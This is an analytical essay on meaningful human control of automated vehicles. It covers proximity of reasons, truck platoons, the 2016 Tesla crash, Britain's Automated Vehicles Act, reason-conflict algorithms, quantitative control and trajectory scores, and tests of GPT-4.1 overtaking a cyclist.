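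The first case concerns distraction. From the end of 2020, Tesla let people play video games on the central screen while the car was moving. Tesla said the games were only for passengers, but nothing stopped a driver who was supposed to be supervising the software from playing. The US road safety regulator opened an investigation in late 2021, after an outcry in the media, and Tesla locked the games in moving vehicles within about a week. In the same year, Mercedes-Benz found that some of its vehicles could show television and internet content while moving, reported itself to the regulator and recalled them. Both companies made an explicit distal update, but Tesla acted under pressure from the public and the regulator, while Mercedes-Benz acted on its own initiative.

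The second case is driver training. In a 2020 study by Shaw, Large and Burnett, cited by Calvert and colleagues, drivers who had only read the manual took almost ten times as long as specially trained drivers to give the road their full attention. A training course is an explicit distal update of the driver. General Motors has applied for a patent on a system that coaches the driver on the road while the software learns about her abilities. Calvert and colleagues class this as implicit proximal updating because the learning happens during driving, even though engineers designed the system deliberately.

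The third case is software that keeps learning. Engineers usually train it towards a narrow goal, such as detecting objects accurately, and it can do well on that goal while the vehicle does something nobody wants. Calvert and colleagues mention a vehicle that failed to recognise a truck crossing its path. They recommend that designers build in a check against a basic set of human reasons.

This last case reveals a problem with defining implicit proximal updating as an increase in meaningful human control, because learning can also reduce control. After a hundred uneventful trips, a driver may learn that she doesn't need to watch the road. Matthias's responsibility gap arose because machines kept learning after they left the factory. Whether experience improves control therefore depends partly on people further away, who have to notice what drivers and software are learning and correct it.

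### Truck platoons: several drivers at once

In a truck platoon, trucks follow one another closely and exchange data by radio, so the following trucks can copy the leader's changes of speed almost immediately. In some systems, they also steer themselves. The short gaps reduce air resistance and save fuel. One design has a gap of 0.3 seconds, or less than seven metres at 80 kilometres an hour. A platoon is a useful test of the ordering because several people sit at a steering wheel but have different degrees of control.

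Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2018), in *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning*, imagine a platoon taking cargo from Eindhoven to the port of Rotterdam. John, the leading driver, has had bad experiences with the signposted exit, so he takes the next one without telling anyone. A few of the following drivers notice, grab the wheel and leave the motorway at the correct exit. The rest follow John into a provincial town and miss their delivery. The head of the company fires everyone who arrived late, on the grounds that each of them could have turned the wheel.

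Each following truck responded to its own driver's proximal reasons, since it would have turned if she had steered, but not to her distal reason, which was to reach the port on time. Its route depended only on John's plan. Calvert and colleagues conclude that even the drivers who took the correct exit lacked meaningful control. They were lucky to react in time, and their trucks would otherwise have gone against their plans too. The company also wanted the cargo at the port, and the trucks that followed John did not respond to that reason either.

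Calvert and colleagues suggest that a truck should follow the lead driver only while his reasons are compatible with its own driver's. In the story, the following trucks would then have taken the correct exit automatically. More automation would have given their drivers more meaningful control, even though they would have done less.

The 2021 paper on platoons describes a more dangerous case. Three trucks approach roadworks that close their lane. The leading driver expects his truck to change lanes by itself, begins to doubt it, and swerves at the last moment. The manoeuvre is too sharp for the following trucks to copy, so their software signals their drivers to take over. The first of these drivers has 1.5 seconds, or about 30 metres, and cannot react in time. Both following trucks crash into the roadworks. In a simulator experiment that Calvert and colleagues cite, 22 professional truck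 drivers needed two to three seconds on average to take over, even when they were monitoring the system.

Somebody or something had operational control throughout, but in Calvert and colleagues' analysis nobody had meaningful control at the critical moment. The leading driver had misunderstood what his truck would do. The following drivers understood the danger, and being near the behaviour gave them a duty to intervene, but they had no time to do so. The designers had built the system for a particular operational design domain, which the trucks had left.

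A driver's position in a platoon also changes during a trip. The leader's decisions affect every truck while the platoon is connected, but only the leader's own truck after it separates. People outside the platoon influence it too. A logistics planner sets its delivery times, a road authority decides where platoons may drive, and a police officer at an accident may direct it into another lane. Job titles alone therefore don't establish who is proximate and who is distant, because that can change over time.

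### Where do designers belong?

Designers act long before a trip, but they determine how hard the vehicle brakes during it. The system proximity framework and the 2025 framework both class designers as distal, which fits when they act but not how finely their decisions control the vehicle.

Some actors are hard to classify as either distant and normative or proximate and operational, because this division combines two distinctions. One is how far a person is from the vehicle's behaviour, and the other is whether they set standards or control movements. These usually coincide, since a legislator is distant and sets standards, while a driver is near and controls movements. The exceptions are the programmer, who controls movements years in advance, and the police officer at a junction, who exercises legal authority on the spot.

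Designers sometimes set standards as well. Mecacci and colleagues discuss vehicles that imitate human drivers, including their habit of speeding on certain roads. Designers who allow this effectively legalise speeding there, although that decision belongs to legislators. *Automated Vehicles* presents designers more modestly, as people whose reasons largely reflect what society and regulators accept. This is plausible where the rule is clear, but the law cannot settle every detail of driving. If no rule specifies how long a vehicle should wait behind a slow cyclist before overtaking, a designer has to decide, and the passenger's comfort may influence the decision.

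It is better to place each of a designer's decisions on the scale separately. Setting a braking distance is operational, preferring motorways is strategic, and permitting the vehicle to speed is normative. This is consistent with the experts placing designers at all four levels, but it means that no single position on the scale describes a designer's influence.

### Vehicles without a driver

A passenger in a level 4 vehicle may choose the destination, but she has no operational role. Calvert describes the human role at levels 4 and 5 as distant monitoring at most.

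When a vehicle has no driver, the people whose reasons bear most immediately on it are outside it. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb is close to the vehicle's behaviour, but she doesn't operate it and probably knows little about its software. In an ordinary car, the driver has immediate reasons that the vehicle should respond to and can also make it respond. Without a driver, these two roles are separate, so "proximate operational actor" no longer describes one kind of person.

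A remote operator only partly replaces the driver. Calvert places remote supervisors on the boundary between proximal and distal influence, but includes them in the core because they can directly affect the technology's behaviour. If a supervisor only approves an occasional detour, nobody supplies operational reasons for the vehicle's movements during the trip, and the designers were the last to supply any. The division between distant normative actors and proximate operational actors therefore works worst for vehicles like these, where designers matter most.

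### The roles in British law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allocates roles without using a proximity scale. It makes an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for ensuring that a vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally. The company has this duty while the vehicle is on the road, however long ago its engineers wrote the code.

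For trips on which nobody inside has to be ready to drive, the Act provides for a licensed operator, who must detect and respond to problems. This role resembles that of the remote supervisor in Calvert's framework, although the licence holder may be a company whose staff do the monitoring.

On other trips, the Act recognises a "user-in-charge", who sits where she could take control but is not driving. She is generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself, but has to take over when it issues a valid request. She keeps some of a driver's other duties, such as having insurance. On the Delft scale, she can move from a strategic to an operational role within seconds. Under the Act, her legal position begins to change when the vehicle issues the request.

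The government is at the far end, as in the Delft models. It must issue safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and it must consult organisations that represent road users when preparing them. In June 2025 it said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Pedestrians and cyclists have no operating role under the Act, so their interests influence the vehicle's behaviour mainly through the safety principles and the companies that have to meet them.

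## Which reason prevails when near and distant reasons conflict

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on drove into the side of a lorry crossing a rural highway in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) summarise the official findings in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*. The car's sensors did not detect the lorry, its automatic emergency braking neither warned the driver nor slowed the car, and investigators detected no action by the driver. Yet the system was working as designed. Tesla argued that the driver had not been monitoring the car properly, although the car had warned him several times to take the wheel.

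Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the crash to show how a car can respond to one of a driver's reasons and not to another. The Tesla responded well to its driver's proximal reasons. If he had braked in time, it would have stopped, and if he had touched the wheel, it would have returned control to him. That would be enough in an ordinary car, because a driver who wants to arrive safely steers and brakes as needed, but this driver had left those tasks to the software. He still wanted to arrive safely, but the car could not detect that this distal reason now conflicted with his decision to let go of the controls.

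On this analysis, the car twice failed to respond to the driver's distal reason. First, it kept driving when he did not react to its warnings, although it could have slowed down gradually and stopped in the emergency lane. Then, just before the crash, it did not perceive the lorry. The first failure is more instructive because the car could have avoided it by treating an unresponsive driver as a reason to stop, without better sensing of the road ahead.

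There is little evidence about the driver's state. He had not touched the controls for a long time, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio infer from this that he meant to give up control. Calvert and colleagues, however, list his state as unknown, and he may have fallen asleep or been taken ill. The argument holds either way, since he presumably did not want to crash. Tracing concerns a separate question, whether anyone understood the car well enough to answer for the crash.

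### Why more automation can mean more control

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude from the crash that more automation can give people more control, as it would have for the truck drivers bound for Rotterdam. Dual-mode vehicles already respond very reliably to intentions such as braking and steering, but less reliably to plans such as getting home safely. Making them respond more reliably to plans takes better automation.

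The argument holds only if the added automation makes the car more responsive to the relevant reasons, and Autopilot in 2016 did not. A driver without Autopilot has to watch the road himself. Autopilot relieved the driver of steering and braking but could not always keep him safe by itself, so for a time neither he nor the software was carrying out his plan to arrive safely. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this a control gap. It suggests that control can fall when a car goes from no automation to partial automation, and rise again once the software can carry out the driver's plans without help.

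A car automated well enough to carry out a driver's plans can also detect when her steering is about to thwart them. This creates a new problem for its designers, who have to decide how the car should respond.

### The two-rule algorithm

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple algorithm as an example of how a highly automated car could make this choice:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
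2. Of the reasons that pass this test, respond to the most proximal.

People can then decide the details of a trip, as long as they stay within their own plans and the law. Two short stories show how this would work.

Lucy is driving home on a foggy night. She is wary of technology and steers by hand, although her car could drive itself. Her intention to steer does not conflict with her plan to get home safely, so the car follows her steering. Then a wrecked car appears in her lane. Lucy cannot see it and intends to go straight on, which now conflicts with getting home safely, so the first rule blocks that intention. Her plan is the most proximal reason left. It does not specify a swerve, so the software works one out, cuts the engine and steers gently round the wreck. Once past it, Lucy pulls over to see what has happened, and the car follows her steering again.

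Automated driving might have been safer for the whole trip, but the car lets Lucy drive because no more distant reason forbids it. If the government had banned manual driving as unsafe, the same algorithm would have kept her from steering at all.

John has worked late, and his car is driving him home when he reaches the same wreck as Lucy at about the same time. The car steers slowly round the wreck and begins to pull over. John knows that he has a duty to stop and help, but he doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. His intention to drive on and his plan to go home both conflict with the duty to rescue, which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place further out on the scale. The first rule therefore blocks both, and only the duty remains. The wheel spins loose, the pedals stop working and the car parks with its hazard lights on. A voice orders John to put on his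 safety vest, get out and help, while the car makes an emergency call.

### Two kinds of conflict

The algorithm treats Lucy and John alike, but their conflicts differ. Lucy's intention conflicts with her own plan only because she has not seen the wreck. If she had known about it, she would have swerved herself. John has seen the wreck and knows his duty. His plan conflicts with a norm that other people hold, and more information would not change his mind.

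The two cases therefore need different justifications. Lucy's car can override her steering for her own sake, by her own standards. Nothing John wants supports stopping, so his car needs some authority over him, such as a law requiring drivers to help. The 2016 crash resembles Lucy's case because the driver's wish to leave the driving to the car conflicted with his own wish to arrive safely. A car that followed the algorithm would have slowed down and stopped for his sake.

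Even a conflict within one person is not always a mistake. Suppose a driver has entered her home address, then steers towards an exit because she has decided to visit a friend. Her new intention conflicts with the more distal plan stored in the car, so on a literal reading the first rule blocks the turn. Whether a driver has made a mistake or changed her plan, the car detects much the same thing, which is that she is steering away from what the stored plan requires. It could treat her latest intention as a new plan unless the manoeuvre is dangerous, which would still protect Lucy from the wreck. The algorithm would then depend on a judgement about danger as well as on proximity.

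Conflicts with other people's norms also vary in difficulty. Calvert and colleagues imagine a driver who decides to ignore a stop sign to get home as soon as possible. They hope that an automated vehicle would stop anyway, and few people would disagree, since ignoring the sign endangers others. John's case is harder because driving on would not injure anyone and his car has already called for help. Whether he should still have to stop depends on how much he could do before an ambulance arrived, which the algorithm does not account for.

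### Problems with the algorithm

Under the first rule, the most distal reason always prevails, however trivial it is. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) mentions a driver who briefly mounts the kerb to let an emergency vehicle pass, which is technically illegal but arguably serves the common good. A car following this rule would stay on the road, because traffic law is more distal than the driver's intention to make way. One could reply that the value of saving lives is more distal still and so overrides the law. This gives a sensible result, but it seems to treat the value as distal because it is important, whereas the scale measures time and complexity.

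The wording of the first rule also has an odd consequence. Suppose an occupant on her way to the airport wants to stop for coffee, but stopping would make her miss her flight, so her plan to catch the flight blocks the stop. Then the police close the only road to the airport. The law now blocks her plan, but the plan still conflicts with the stop, so the car does not stop for coffee even though she can no longer catch the flight. Designers could fix this by starting with the most distal reason and discarding each reason that fails before testing the next.

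A harder problem arises when two distal reasons conflict. Suppose a driver is rushing an injured child to hospital and wants to exceed the speed limit. If the rush counts only as her plan for the trip, the speed limit prevails, even on an empty road. If it also expresses society's norm that people should save lives, it may be about as distal as the speed limit. In that case, neither reason can veto the other, and the second rule does not determine which prevails because neither is more proximal.

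The two-rule algorithm compares how distant reasons are instead of weighing them. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, holds that a system must identify the relevant reasons, weigh them against each other and then decide what to do, but also argues that weighing may not single out one best action. Suppose a passenger wants to be home in time for a football match but doesn't want the car to take sharp turns at high speed. Both wishes concern the same trip, so the proximity scale hardly separates them. Weighing rules out reckless driving, but there may be no correct answer to how much comfort the passenger should give up to arrive two minutes earlier.

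The algorithm also lets a car lock out its occupant. Normally, touching the wheel or pedals of a dual-mode vehicle returns control to the driver, which is why the 2016 Tesla responded so well to proximal reasons. John's car disables the wheel and pedals just when he uses them. He is in the wrong here, but he might have been driving away from a fire or from someone threatening him. The car could easily misclassify this as indifference, and he would have no way to correct it. The car could instead let him drive on and explain himself to a court afterwards, as drivers do now.

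### Other policies

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio anticipate some of this criticism. They describe the algorithm as one policy among several, and one that seems to put safety and society's rules ahead of individual freedom. Other policies could favour the user by giving some proximal reasons priority over distal ones. They also do not advocate cars that force people to help at accidents. They consider the choice of which reasons a vehicle should track a normative question on which reasonable people and policymakers may disagree.

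This is a fair reply to anyone who reads the algorithm as a finished proposal. It also means the proximity scale alone does not determine which reason should prevail. The table shows what three simple policies would do in the two stories.

| Policy | Lucy | John |
|---|---|---|
| The more distal reason wins | The car swerves | The car stops |
| The more proximal reason wins | The car hits the wreck | The car drives on |
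| A person's own plans can block her intentions, but other people's norms cannot | The car swerves | The car drives on |

Always favouring the proximal reason is unacceptable because it would let Lucy crash. The policy in the last row protects her and leaves John free, but it would also let a driver ignore a stop sign, so it needs exceptions for norms that protect other people from harm. To apply it, designers would also have to know whose reason each one is, which they cannot determine from distance alone.

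Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues replace the veto with adjustable weights. In their simulation, a car is behind a slow cyclist on a road where overtaking is illegal. It can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. A policymaker cares about the traffic rules, the driver about time, and the cyclist about having enough room and not having a car behind her for long. The simulation scores each option on how well it suits each person, and the weights set how much each person's score counts.

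With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. The overtaking manoeuvre won because its advantages on other counts made up for leaving the cyclist the least room, a danger that a veto can prevent. No option was best under all weightings, and small changes in the weights could abruptly change the winner. Suryana and colleagues leave open which weights are ethically right.

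Suryana and colleagues multiply the scores by a balance factor to discourage designers from ignoring anyone. The factor is 1 when everyone has equal weight and 0 when someone has none. For a given set of weights, it is the same for all four options, so it can indicate that the weights are uneven but cannot change which option scores highest, except by reducing every score to zero.

Designers can also separate detecting a conflict from resolving it. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) describes software that signals when a vehicle's planned path may no longer fit someone's reasons, and makes the vehicle plan again. The paper leaves the question of whose reasons should prevail to future work.

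### Can a machine recognise reasons?

All these policies seem to require a car that understands what people want, why they want it and when their reasons conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge the objection that machines might not have this kind of intelligence soon. They reply that the objection is based on a misunderstanding of tracking, because the system that has to respond to reasons includes people, roads and institutions as well as the vehicle. People in the system can recognise some of the reasons, and designers can build responses to others into the technology in advance.

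The reply works well in Lucy's case. Her car only has to detect and avoid an obstacle. It does not need to identify her plan to get home safely, because engineers know that practically every driver has that plan. Similarly, a car can stop when its driver is unresponsive without identifying the cause.

John's case is more demanding because his car has to recognise that there has been an accident, that he has a duty to help and that he is trying to leave. Engineers could program a car to stop at every wreck, but it would then stop even where help had already arrived. A remote operator could judge the situation, but would have to do so within seconds. People elsewhere in the system can settle the priorities beforehand, but someone or something still has to recognise at the time which case has arisen.

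Recent AI models may be able to do some of this. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which can interpret images and text. Each model received a picture and a description of a car behind a cyclist on a road with a double solid line, and had to decide whether to overtake. In some runs it also received a list of 13 kinds of reasons that experts had given in interviews. The list put avoiding physical harm first and included an instruction to weigh the other reasons against each other, so it combined a narrow veto with weighing.

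Without the list, no model overtook. With the list and instructions to reason step by step, the largest model overtook in all 30 runs and the smallest in eight. Most of the experts had also favoured overtaking. The list clearly changed the decisions, but the models always received all 13 kinds of reasons together, so the experiment does not show which ones affected them.

A further experiment used the largest model and varied the circumstances of overtaking with an oncoming car. The model overtook more often when the oncoming car was further away, as one would hope. But when the description mentioned that the passenger was in a hurry, the estimated probability of overtaking fell from 12.4 to 5.6 per cent, although the researchers had expected it to rise. A policy can reasonably give little weight to a passenger's hurry, but here the hurry made the model less likely to do what she wanted.

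The length allowed for the model's explanation mattered even more. In one test, the oncoming car was 8.5 seconds away. The model overtook in 28 of 30 runs when it could explain itself at any length, and in none when it had to keep the explanation to a few sentences. Nobody's reasons differed between the two conditions, so a system that tracked them should have behaved the same way in both. Suryana and colleagues left out newer models because of cost and limited access, so current models may not have these failures. Researchers could use the same test to check.

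## Putting the model into numbers

Before a vehicle can follow any policy for handling conflicting reasons, engineers have to turn those reasons into quantities that software can compare. Calvert and Mecacci made a first attempt at this for road traffic in 2020. They considered one manoeuvre, in which a level 4 car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-way city street and must decide when to overtake and how much room to leave.

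### The equations of 2020

Calvert and Mecacci treat meaningful human control as a matter of degree, and calculate it by adding its two conditions:

*Control* = *Tracking* + *Tracing*

Tracking is itself a sum, because the model includes two human reasons:

*Tracking* = *Safety* + *Time*

*Safety* stands for the tactical reason not to cause an accident or make anyone feel unsafe. It combines the car's speed with the logarithms of its distances from the cyclist and the centre line. The score rises as these distances grow, falls as the car goes faster, and always lies between 0 and 1. Calvert and Mecacci chose logarithms because driving very close to something is dangerous, but the danger falls quickly with distance.

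*Time* stands for the strategic reason of a driver who wants a short trip:

*Time* = 0.8 × *g*(*T*) + 0.2 × (*v*₀ − |*v* − *v*₀|) / *v*₀

Here *T* is the time the car takes to get past the cyclist, *v* is its speed and *v*₀ is the driver's desired speed. The function *g* falls steeply as *T* grows, then levels off. Most of the score therefore depends on the delay, and the rest on how close the car is to the desired speed.

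Tracing is a product:

*Tracing* = *Knowledge* × *Capacity*

*Knowledge* = 0.4 + 0.6 × *e*(*k*)

*Capacity* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 2 × *b*/*k*)

Here *k* is the number of times the car has met a cyclist, and *b* is the number of those encounters that went badly. The function *e* grows from 0 towards 1 with experience. The base levels are 0.4 and 0.5, and the 2 in the last formula is a penalty factor for bad encounters. If 10 of the first 100 encounters go badly, the bracket equals 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, and capacity is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. With these settings, capacity equals the share of encounters that went well.

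The car starts to overtake when

2 × *Knowledge* × *Capacity* × *Safety* > *Time*

The factor of 2 only brings the two sides to a similar size. A low *Time* score makes overtaking more likely because it means the driver's wish for a short trip is not being met. Suppose *Safety* is 0.5. A car with knowledge and capacity of 0.9 each overtakes once *Time* drops below 0.81. A beginner with a clean record, with a knowledge of 0.4 and a capacity of 1, overtakes only once *Time* drops below 0.4. Unlike the two-rule algorithm, this rule lets one reason trade off against another, although a *Safety* score of zero still rules out overtaking.

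### Two hundred encounters with a cyclist

Calvert and Mecacci simulated 200 encounters and gave the car up to 60 seconds to pass the cyclist in each. The cyclist rode at a steady 4 metres per second, about half a metre from the kerb, and weaved from side to side in a partly random pattern. The car's desired speed was 12 metres per second. Subtracting the widths of a car and a cyclist from the lane left 1.2 metres to divide up. To pass fully, the car had to gain 12 metres on the cyclist, which takes 1.5 seconds at these speeds.

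The car decided whether to overtake based on the gap at that moment and could not predict the cyclist's next swerve. It did not revise the decision once it began to overtake. If the cyclist moved into its path during the pass, the encounter counted as bad, and the two could have collided without an emergency manoeuvre. Each bad encounter lowered the car's capacity and added one centimetre to its target distance for future encounters. Within an encounter, the software searched for the distance and speed that gave the highest tracking score. The search excluded tracing because tracing changes only between encounters.

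As the car gained experience, it made bad passes less often and got past the cyclist sooner, and the control score rose. The car kept to its desired speed throughout, so it learned only about distance and timing.

The control score would have tended to rise even if the share of bad passes had stayed the same, because knowledge in the model grows with every encounter, however badly it goes. Calvert and Mecacci did not compare their car with any other, arguing that such a comparison would not be valid because existing methods do not capture the ethical considerations in their model. But a simpler rule, such as leaving more room after every near miss, might have reduced the bad passes just as well. Calvert and Mecacci present the case as a demonstration of the mechanism and warn against reading much into the absolute values.

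### What the control score leaves out

Calvert and Mecacci say that adding tracking and tracing with equal weights is an arbitrary choice, and that they know of no evidence for or against it. But the theory gives a reason against adding them, because both are necessary for meaningful human control, and in a sum a high score on one can make up for a failure on the other.

Suppose one car has a tracking score of 1.8 and a tracing score of 0, while another has 1.0 and 0.7. Adding the scores gives 1.8 and 1.7, so the first car seems to be under more control even though it completely fails one of the two conditions. Multiplying them would give 0 and 0.7 and put the cars in the right order. Calvert and Mecacci already multiply knowledge by capacity for the same reason, since knowing how to drive is irrelevant for someone who can neither move nor give instructions. Even with equal weights, tracking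 also counts for more in the sum, because it can reach about 2 and tracing only 1.

The tracing score also does not measure whether a person understands the system and their own responsibility for it, as the tracing condition requires. Calvert and Mecacci assume that the driver or the designers are aware of their role, so the score depends only on the car's experience and its record of successful passes. A car that had learned to overtake perfectly would therefore get nearly full marks for tracing even if no human understood how it did so, which is close to the situation that worried Matthias.

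The model also omits large parts of the proximity scale. Calvert and Mecacci exclude norms, moral standards and laws because they are too complex to model, and they assume that the operational reasons involved in overtaking are always met. This leaves one tactical and one strategic reason. The scale helped them list reasons, but no term in the calculation measures how close a reason is to the car's behaviour. Every number in the simulation would stay the same if *Safety* were called normative and *Time* operational. Calvert and Mecacci encourage other researchers to propose better-founded formulas.

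### A separate score for each person

Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral dissertation at Delft, develops two such proposals. One is the supervisory software from *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, which runs alongside a car's ordinary planning software. It gives a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist separate scores between 0 and 1 for how well the car's behaviour fits their reasons:

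- The policymaker's score is 1 while the car stays on its own side of the road, and *e*^(−0.2*d*) when it is *d* metres over the centre line.
- The driver's score is 1 until the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. After *t* seconds it is *e*^(−0.2(*t* − 10)).
- The cyclist's score is the product of a distance score and a comfort score. The distance score is *e*^(−0.2(8 − *x*)) when the car is *x* metres away and closer than 8 metres. The comfort score falls in the same way as the driver's, but starts to do so after 5 seconds of close following.

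Suryana based the distances and times on studies of how cyclists and drivers behave. The 0.2 sets how fast the scores fall, and designers can adjust it. If the lowest of the three scores drops below 0.7, the software makes the car plan a new path. Using the lowest score avoids the main weakness of the 2020 sum, because a high score for the driver cannot offset a low score for the cyclist.

Suryana tested the software in a simulation in which a car follows a slow cyclist on a narrow road and is not allowed to use the other lane. Without supervision, the car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. The policymaker's score stayed at 1, the driver's fell almost to zero, and the cyclist's declined more unevenly. With supervision, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after about 11.5 seconds. The car then planned a path through the other lane, overtook the cyclist and reached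 its goal after 18 seconds. The policymaker's and cyclist's scores dipped during the pass, and all three scores returned to 1 afterwards.

The 17-second difference is mostly because overtaking a slow cyclist is faster than following one. The unsupervised car stayed behind because its planner assigned a high penalty to areas that traffic rules prohibit. After the alarm, the planner could lower this penalty and consider the other lane. Lowering it gives the driver's impatience priority over the traffic rule, and this happens in the planner, outside the scoring. Suryana acknowledges that the alarm also cannot determine whether overtaking would be safe, for example on a hilly road with poor visibility.

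Setting the threshold also requires a judgement about the law. Under the policymaker's formula, a car can be almost 1.8 metres over the centre line before the score reaches 0.7, but a police officer would probably say it broke the rule as soon as it crossed the line.

### Scoring several paths

The supervisory software can reject a path but cannot choose a better one. Suryana's other proposal is the trajectory scoring introduced earlier, in which a car compares three ways of overtaking a cyclist with staying behind. Suryana and colleagues calculate the score of a path as

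*Score* = *B* × (*w*₁*F*₁ + *w*₂*F*₂ + *w*₃*F*₃)

*F*₁, *F*₂ and *F*₃ measure how well the path suits the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist. Each is that person's average score over every moment of the path, calculated with formulas much like those of the supervisory software. The weights *w* add up to 1. In the simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 kilometres an hour on a rural road seven metres wide, with a speed limit of 30 and no oncoming traffic.

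The balance factor *B* is the product of two terms:

*B* = (1 − *D*) × *m*

*D* measures how far the weights are from being equal. It is the root mean square difference between the weights and one third, divided by the square root of one third. The other term, *m*, is the smallest weight divided by one third. If the driver has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, *D* is about 0.33 and *m* is 0.6, so *B* is about 0.40. Suryana and colleagues give 0.487 for this case, which does not match their formula. The error does not affect which path wins, because *B* is the same for every path. The dissertation suggests that a designer who wants strict obedience to the law may also have to change the balance factor, but this would not work for the same reason.

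The formulas may explain why the path with the smallest gap won when the weights were equal. Under the supervisory software's thresholds, a car that spends three seconds of a 20-second period two metres over the centre line gets an average policymaker score of 0.95. If it stays behind the cyclist for all 20 seconds, the average driver score falls to 0.72. Three seconds of illegal driving therefore lower the policymaker's score much less than ten seconds of impatience lower the driver's.

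The cyclist's formula also penalises close passes only lightly. With the 8-metre threshold, a car half a metre from the cyclist gets a distance score of 0.22, and a car one and a half metres away gets 0.27. These passes feel very different to a cyclist, but their scores differ by only 0.05, and only for a second or two of the path. A small gap also keeps the car closer to its own lane, which raises the policymaker's score. The closest pass ranking first is therefore better evidence of how these formulas work than of what cyclists, drivers and policymakers want.

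Averaging over time causes much of this, since a brief danger has little effect on the average of a long path. Suryana notes that designers could combine the moments differently. For instance, they could score a path by its worst moment, as the supervisory software in effect does. Close passes would then count for more, but the cyclist's formula would still have to distinguish better between 0.5 and 1.5 metres.

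Trajectory scoring makes priorities visible. Suryana points out that people can also use it in reverse, starting from a car's decision and working out which weights could have produced it. A regulator could do this without seeing the manufacturer's source code. It would usually find a range of weights, because many combinations lead to the same choice. But it could still learn, for example, that a car's behaviour makes sense only if the cyclist counts for very little, and then ask the manufacturer who decided this.

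As in the 2020 model, proximity does not enter the calculation. The calculation adds the policymaker's distal reason and the cyclist's proximal one to the same sum in the same way. A designer could give distal reasons larger or smaller weights, but would have to justify this on grounds other than proximity.

### Testing whether stated reasons change a decision

Trajectory scoring requires a car that produces several possible paths for comparison. Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which interpret images and text and can recommend a manoeuvre directly. They can also explain their recommendations, but a plausible explanation may have had no influence on the decision. *CARE-Drive*, the experiment with GPT-4.1 described in the previous section, therefore tests such models from the outside. Suryana and colleagues compare two decisions about the same scene *S*:

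*D*₀ = *f*(*S*, instruction without reasons)

*D*₁ = *f*(*S*, instruction with reasons)

Here *f* is the model. If *D*₁ regularly differs from *D*₀, the stated reasons affect the model's output. This comparison is closer to the original meaning of tracking than a score is, because tracking concerns what a system would do if people's reasons were different.

In the first stage, Suryana and colleagues looked for the model and the reasoning format that agreed most often with the experts, most of whom favoured overtaking. The model could answer directly, reason step by step, or examine the two options as separate branches before choosing. Given the list of reasons but no reasoning format, the largest model chose to overtake in 20 of 30 runs, the mid-sized one in 15 and the smallest in none. Step-by-step reasoning raised these numbers to 30, 28 and 8, and branching raised them to 30, 25 and 11.

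Suryana and colleagues then tried the largest model in three scenes, with explanations either unlimited in length or limited to a few sentences. The table shows how often it overtook in 30 runs.

| Scene | Step by step, unlimited | Step by step, short | Branching, unlimited | Branching, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other vehicles | 15 | 29 | 23 | 29 |
| Oncoming car, 8.5 seconds away | 9 | 0 | 28 | 0 |
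| Another vehicle behind | 5 | 3 | 12 | 1 |

The length of the explanation had opposite effects in different scenes. On an empty road, the model overtook more often when it had to be brief. With an oncoming car, it overtook only when it could write at length. In the unlimited branching format, it overtook slightly more often with an oncoming car than without one (28 to 23), though the difference could be due to chance. These results don't suggest that the model responds consistently to the reason not to cause a crash.

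Suryana and colleagues chose the branching format for the second stage because it agreed best with the experts overall. This format led the model to overtake often, so the agreement is partly a result of the selection. They acknowledge that agreement with the experts does not show whether the model used the reasons well.

In the second stage, the scene always included an oncoming car. Suryana and colleagues varied five factors, which gave 120 combinations, and ran each 30 times. They then estimated the probability *p* of overtaking with a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes:

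ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −1.953 + 3.015*G* + 1.330*C* − 0.872*H* − 0.049*F* − 4.184*L*

*G* is the time until the car would meet the oncoming one, rescaled so that 1.7 seconds is 0 and 8.5 seconds is 1. *C* is 1 if another vehicle is behind, *H* is 1 if the passenger is in a hurry, and *L* is 1 if the explanation must be short. *F* is the time already spent behind the cyclist, rescaled so that 12 seconds is 0 and 24 seconds is 1.

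A positive term makes overtaking more likely. With the longest gap and a vehicle behind, the right-hand side is −1.953 + 3.015 + 1.330 = 2.392, which gives a probability of 92 per cent. Asking for a short explanation subtracts 4.184 and reduces the probability to 14 per cent. The time spent behind the cyclist had no clear effect, although delay is the main reason to overtake.

The regression overestimates how often the model overtook at the shortest gap, when an oncoming car was 1.7 seconds away. It gives a probability of 12.4 per cent, rising to 34.9 per cent with a vehicle behind. Those rates would be alarming, but the model hardly ever overtook in the actual runs at that gap. The effect of a vehicle behind also depends on the scene. It made overtaking more likely in the second stage, but on a road without oncoming traffic it cut the number of overtakes in the unlimited branching format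 from 23 to 12.

The model was also too slow for the road when its explanations could be any length. It took between 17 and 20 seconds on average to answer, by which time an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away would have passed. These long explanations had produced most of the overtaking in the second stage. Short answers took four to six seconds, so Suryana and colleagues used short explanations when they connected the model to a driving simulator. The car behaved sensibly, overtaking the cyclist when the road was empty and staying behind when another car was coming.

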